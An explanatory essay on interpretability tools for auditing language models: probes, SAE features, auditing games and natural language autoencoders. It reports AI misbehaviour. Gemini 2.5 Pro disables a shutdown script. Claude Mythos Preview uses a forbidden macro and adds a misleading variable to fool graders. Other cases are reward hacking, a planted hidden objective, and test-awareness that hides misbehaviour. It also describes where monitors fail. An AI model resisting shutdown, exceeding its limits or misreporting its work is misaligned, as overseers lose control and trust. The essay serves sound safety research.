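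Training a probe is the obvious choice for catching misbehaviour that researchers already know about. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Goodfire built probes to detect this signal in real time, even though Cammarata, who works there, considers most neurons readable.

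### Looking for an objective that nobody has named

Nobody can train a probe for a kind of misbehaviour they haven't thought of. An auditing game tests whether investigators can discover such misbehaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have flaws that a model can exploit. Four teams then investigated the trained model without knowing its objective.

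Three teams found the objective. Between them, they used SAE features, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. This is weak evidence that access mattered, because even if it made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the one without it. We also can't tell from the game how much the SAE features contributed, because the teams with access to the model's internals could also search the training data, and a team that finds documents about the objective there may not need features at all.

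SAE features can still give investigators leads. An auditor can list the features that are unusually active while a model answers, read their descriptions, and use prompts to test anything suspicious. A feature doesn't need to catch every case, because one correct lead may be enough. But if the important feature has a wrong description, as the Italy feature did when it was described as being about scientific authors, the auditor will probably skip it.

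*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. It describes SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but recommends building a dataset instead once there is a clear thing to study.

Neurons can also help auditors find misbehaviour. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, and used the differences to find hidden behaviours. They tested models with backdoors, where a particular cue triggers the bad behaviour, and models in which training on a narrow task had caused broader misbehaviour. The comparison lets an auditor concentrate on what has changed, but it requires access to the original model and won't single out a problem that existed before fine-tuning.

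More recent audits use AI agents as investigators. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that, on an automated benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents given written explanations of the model's activations did better than agents without them. Some succeeded without access to the training data, so their success can't have come from searching it.

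### Is usefulness the right test?

Nanda and colleagues argue that interpretability research should measure its progress with tasks. Their team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that reconstructed activations with less error. But they couldn't tell how much the smaller error mattered, and they say they learned much more from tasks such as detection. They recommend asking of any task whether success would convince you that you had made progress toward your goal.

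They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one experiment, a model had to solve maths problems and would be shut down if it asked for the next one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Without interpreting any features, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

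But black-box tests can also mislead. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model misbehaved in 0% of cases, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues cite this as an example of interpretability helping with a real problem, but add that SAE features did no better here than an ordinary steering direction.

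The objection to judging methods by tasks is that a method can win without anyone understanding why it works. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods need extra resources but must compete with black-box methods that don't. Researchers then pursue only the methods that win, even if others would have taught them more. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post made a related point about science in general, that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries.

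One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets shows why it matters to understand a detector even when it works. A single SAE feature distinguished text written by ChatGPT from text written by people with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and in this dataset the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human ones were more likely to end in a space. The feature looks like a good detector of AI writing if judged only by this task, but anyone who reads the examples it fires on can see that it would fail if the texts had different endings.

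But the researchers could find the problem without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The probe responded most strongly to punctuation too. The example therefore supports examining what a detector responds to before trusting it, but it doesn't show that SAE features are the best detectors to examine.

Results on another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, are more favourable to SAEs. One SAE feature seemed to conflict with many of the labels. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for about 25% of them. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the feature matched the majority verdict more often than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did. An SAE can't learn errors from the labels as a probe can, because it is trained without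 them. But the researchers used the labels to pick the feature, and the ordinary probe also revealed that the dataset had errors.

Nanda and colleagues accept that researchers can optimise for a task and forget what it was meant to measure. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task could differ from the real problem. They regard auditing games as tasks that test understanding.

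For known misbehaviour with good labeled examples, the evidence favours trained probes, so researchers need a reason to take the extra trouble of using readable features. For unknown misbehaviour, researchers can use an auditing game to test whether features help investigators who haven't been told what to look for. The harder problem is that somebody planted the objective in these games, and a model that developed its own bad objective might represent it less clearly. Three successes in one game can't rule out that possibility.

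Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved toward practical uses. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. He is concerned that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Reading the written reasoning worked for Gemini's confusion about shutdown, but it may work less often in future. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful while he is still exploring.

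### An experiment on the scores themselves

None of these studies measures the correlation between a feature's autointerpretation score and how well it detects misbehaviour. The closest result comes from Tian and colleagues, who found a weak correlation between these scores and how reliably features fired on new texts. Those texts weren't specifically about misbehaviour, and the test didn't count false alarms.

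An experiment could answer the question directly:

1. Collect responses in which a model did and did not misbehave, covering several kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers should know the right answers from how they set up each situation, for example by giving the model a test on which it can cheat.
2. For each kind, choose features whose descriptions suggest a connection, without looking at their scores. Add features that labeled examples pick out but whose descriptions suggest nothing relevant.
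3. Score every feature on ordinary text, using several draws of passages.
4. Set each feature's alarm so that it goes off for one harmless response in 1,000. Then measure the share of misbehaviour that it catches in situations that played no part in choosing it.
5. Calculate the correlation between the scores and these shares separately for each kind of misbehaviour, then combine the results.

The harmless responses should include near misses, such as a short story about a fraud or an honest answer to a question about lying. Without them, a feature for the topic of deception would look like a detector of deception by the model. The second group of features is meant to show how many good detectors an auditor would miss by relying on descriptions.

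Repeating the scoring is essential, because random error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If $R$ is the reliability of the score and the detection results have no error of their own, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

Van der Ben and colleagues found a reliability of 0.18 for detection on Pythia. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.21, and an experiment would need about 170 features to have an 80% chance of finding it. Averaging ten draws would raise the observed correlation to about 0.41 and reduce the number of features needed to about 44. A single SAE may not have that many features related to one kind of misbehaviour, so researchers would probably have to combine results from several SAEs and behaviours.

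They should also train an ordinary probe on the same examples and record how well a randomly chosen feature from each group does. If high-scoring features help to catch much more misbehaviour than randomly chosen ones, auditors with hundreds of leads could start with the highest-scoring leads. If they don't, auditors would do better to ignore the scores and spend the time testing each lead on the model.

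## Are written readings of a model's activations easier to check?

An auditor who looks for leads among features can find only what is on a fixed list. A newer approach replaces the list with a language model that receives another model's activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about what they contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. Its explanations are easy to read, but in one respect they are harder to check than a feature's description. A scorer can test a description on hundreds of passages because it applies wherever the feature fires, whereas an NLA's explanation applies only to the activations at a single token in one text.

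### Writing an explanation and rebuilding the activations

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an estimate of the activations, $\hat{h}(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error:

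$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by regression, from explanations paired with the activations they came from. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activations $\bar{h}$:

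$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5, an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 would have an error of 0.15.

A plain copy of a language model writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a token, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor both need a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Opus saw only the text, so its answers were guesses. The verbalizer learned to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the answers. After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models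 in the study.

### What does the training reward?

Like the scorer in an autointerpretation pipeline, the reconstructor predicts activations from a written description. But it trains alongside the verbalizer, so it can adapt to patterns in the verbalizer's output. Suppose the verbalizer names a Korean king whenever a text is about Korean history, whether or not the text mentions him. The reconstructor can learn that such a name indicates Korean history, and the reconstruction error will fall even when the text doesn't mention the king.

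Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this objection in general terms, arguing that rebuilding the activations tests whether a text contains enough information to identify them, not whether it describes them correctly. An experiment by Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, supports this argument. They gave an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on entirely implausible statements. It rebuilt activations almost as well as normal NLAs did, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good FVE therefore doesn't show that an explanation makes sense. The NLAs were fairly robust to two smaller flaws in the warm start, irrelevant statements and a prevailing sentiment in Claude's guesses.

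The two halves could also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The warm start probably helps prevent a private code. In some early runs without it, the explanations became garbled while the FVE rose.

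Some true information earns no reward at all. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, imagine activations that are equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The squared error is 0 if the reconstructor gives the right direction, 2 if it gives a perpendicular one and 4 if it gives the opposite one. Without an explanation, any guess has an average error of

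$$\frac{0 + 2 + 2 + 4}{4} = 2$$

If the explanation is "horizontal" and that is correct, the reconstructor can rule out up and down, which halves the possibilities. But guessing left or right still gives an average error of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, the same as without the explanation.

The training also never requires the verbalizer to rule out a false account. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the consequences on one published NLA, using its reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. The reconstructor rebuilt activations from the NLA's own explanation and from alternative texts, and the test compared how closely each result matched the real activations. When the alternatives were explanations of other conversations, the NLA's own explanation gave the closest match in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one claim changed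 to something false, the original gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time. With a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is compatible with guessing.

Denamganaï treated the NLA's own explanation as the true account. Such explanations usually contain several false claims, so the test compared a text that had some errors with a text that had one more. This makes the reconstructor's difficulty less surprising, but an auditor checking whether one particular claim is true has the same difficulty.

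### The right theme and the wrong facts

Researchers call the false claims confabulations. Lek and colleagues give an example from a text about a man called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it produced the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each explanation into checkable claims and judged whether each was true of the text and how specific it was. Claims about the theme, such as that a text concerned the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about names. Many false claims were still related to the text. For example, one explanation of a text on Korean historical records included a reference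 to a particular chronicle that the text did not mention.

True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations of the earlier tokens. Anthropic's auditors therefore give more weight to a claim that appears at several tokens. This rule is sensible, but the explanations are not independent. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it could repeat the same mistake. Themes may also recur more than details, in which case the rule would partly favour vaguer claims.

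Another way to check an explanation is to delete a claim and measure how much the rebuilding error rises. The error rose more when the researchers deleted a true claim than when they deleted a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

Lek and colleagues measured how common confabulation is in the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A DeepSeek model compared each claim with the text up to the token whose activation was being described. For two larger models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, it rated 76% of the claims as either unsupported or contradicted by the text. The rates for smaller models were mostly higher. Lek and colleagues also tested NLAs they had trained themselves, with the standard reward and with one of their own.

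| Model | Released by Anthropic | Retrained, standard reward | Retrained, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These explanations were still informative. A language model that read only an explanation from Anthropic's NLAs picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

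The figures may overstate how often an NLA misreads the activations, because they measure whether the text supports the NLA's explanation. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt gives Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's explanation at the line break mentions "rabbit", the word Claude then uses to end the second line. A judge who saw only the text up to the line break could count this correct reading of the model's plan as unsupported, because "rabbit" hasn't appeared yet.

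Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, whereas Lek and colleagues found that it rose as the FVE improved. The rise was at most about 11 points, so most of the false claims were already present after the warm start. One possible reason is that Opus could quote the text in its guesses, while the verbalizer has to produce the same kind of details from the activations at one token. Those activations may not contain the details, so the verbalizer may have learned to make up plausible ones.

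Both studies depend on a language model to judge the claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) avoids this by filling in templates for a story and a marketplace, so that a program can work out the true content of the activations exactly, but the texts are artificial.

### Can a different reward make the explanations truer?

The new reward in the table comes from a method called Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives a copy of the activations with random noise added and uses the text to help remove the noise, rather than rebuilding the activations from the text alone. In the example with four directions, the noisy copy may narrow the options to right and up, and the word "horizontal" is then enough to identify the direction as right. Confabulation grew much less under this reward, and the explanations stayed about as informative. But most claims were still unsupported, because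 Flow-NLA also rewards text for predicting activations, with no check on whether the text is true.

In July 2026, one researcher tried training an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B with a direct reward for checked facts. Initially, about 90% of the NLA's specific claims had no support in the text, but those details carried much of the information. Swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same type reduced the FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the themes and keeping the details reduced it by only 0.07. The researcher then added a reward term for the share of names and numbers in the explanation that also appear in the original text. Over 800 more training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE barely changed (0.413 to 0.419).

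So an NLA can become more accurate about details without getting worse at reconstructing the activations. But more than half of the details still failed the check, even though the check is easy to pass. It looks for exact matches, so an explanation that says Alice lent Bob a book passes even if Bob lent it to Alice. It also covers only what anyone can verify by reading the text, and not claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the reason for using an NLA.

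### Checking suspicions that the model does not voice

Ordinary benchmarks don't show whether an NLA can read such things. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that a method can do well on the usual benchmarks for this kind of tool without access to the internals of the model under study. They also found that the texts often reflected the knowledge of the model that wrote them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably score highly on all their benchmarks too, and they use these benchmarks only to compare NLAs with one another.

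Independent evidence is more convincing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

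The researchers also edited explanations and measured the effect on the model. For the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time. This may only show that adding "mouse" makes the model write "mouse". In a better test, the model's instructions included a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations made odd numbers much more common, although the edit favoured no particular number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's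 public interface.

The most important test concerned evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. When a model doesn't mention a suspicion, nobody can look up whether it had one, so the researchers instead checked whether the NLA's results moved in the expected direction. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the explanations. If any of the 50 indicated awareness of a test, the response counted as aware. They then made three comparisons:

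- Tests against real use. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, the rate was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.
- Steering. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations in the main experiment, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
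- Realism. After Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The comparison with real use matters more than the grader's 97% agreement with two of the researchers, because each response gets 50 chances to count as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 100, it would flag about

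$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

of all responses. A rate below 1% in ordinary conversations means that it wrongly flagged fewer than one explanation in 5,000 there. It could make more mistakes on benchmark questions, which look like tests whatever the model makes of them.

This leaves some doubt about what the NLA detects. One explanation that counted as aware described a "GPQA-style question", and GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions. A model can represent a question's resemblance to a benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it. More realistic prompts would lower the rate of explanations counted as aware whether the model suspected a test or only registered the resemblance. Steering shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when researchers add it to the activations, but it doesn't show that the model suspected a test on its own.

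The NLA also missed suspicions that the model stated outright. In a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 randomly chosen tokens often included none from the relevant sentence, but even the explanations at tokens next to it gave no sign that the model suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the NLA's detection rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model thinks it is in a test.

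### Results in an audit

The auditing task used the game with a planted objective, in which a model exploits the known flaws of reward models. This time the investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which won if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, and agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with SAE features. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected them.

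A 13% win rate is low for a single investigation, but an auditor can repeat the investigation. If the runs were independent, at least one of ten runs would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The auditor would then have to recognise the right answer among ten reports, most of them wrong.

The advantage also depended on the conditions. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer named some of the model's habits but not the underlying idea. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on those documents, so some of what it wrote may have come from that training and not from the activations. This may not matter to an auditor, who can use a correct lead from either source, but it matters more for the claim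 that the NLA was reading the model's thoughts.

During testing, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" in its code. Anyone who read the code could see that the variable was false. The NLA's explanations added a motive, describing the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. The motive is the most useful part of the explanations for an investigator, but nobody can check it against the text.

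### Asking questions instead

Activation oracles, a related tool, also receive a model's activations, but they answer a researcher's question about them, such as whether the model is aware that it is being tested. They learn from activations paired with questions whose answers are already known, for example because an instruction earlier in the text determines how the model will behave. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes tests on four auditing tasks, including one in which the oracle has to find a secret word that a model hints at but never states.

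Because the answers are known, researchers can train and score an oracle on whether it is right, which they can't do with an NLA. But they can get such answers only for properties they already know how to set up. An oracle can also guess from the question. If it is asked whether a model represents its user as Russian, it could answer yes because the question suggests it, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without being prompted.

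Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the score by about 10%. When they asked why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They found such mistakes harder to spot than those of an NLA, because an oracle's answer always addresses the researcher's question. They used a minimal training recipe, so better-trained oracles may make fewer of these mistakes.

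### From research tool to monitor

The compute an NLA needs limits how much text it can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for each token it reads, while a probe needs only a small calculation per token. A 10,000-token transcript would therefore require about 5 million tokens of explanations. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of anything much longer, or to run an NLA on all the text a model produces during training.

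Even so, demand for such tools is growing. In the December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Investigations of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on outside organisations, also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
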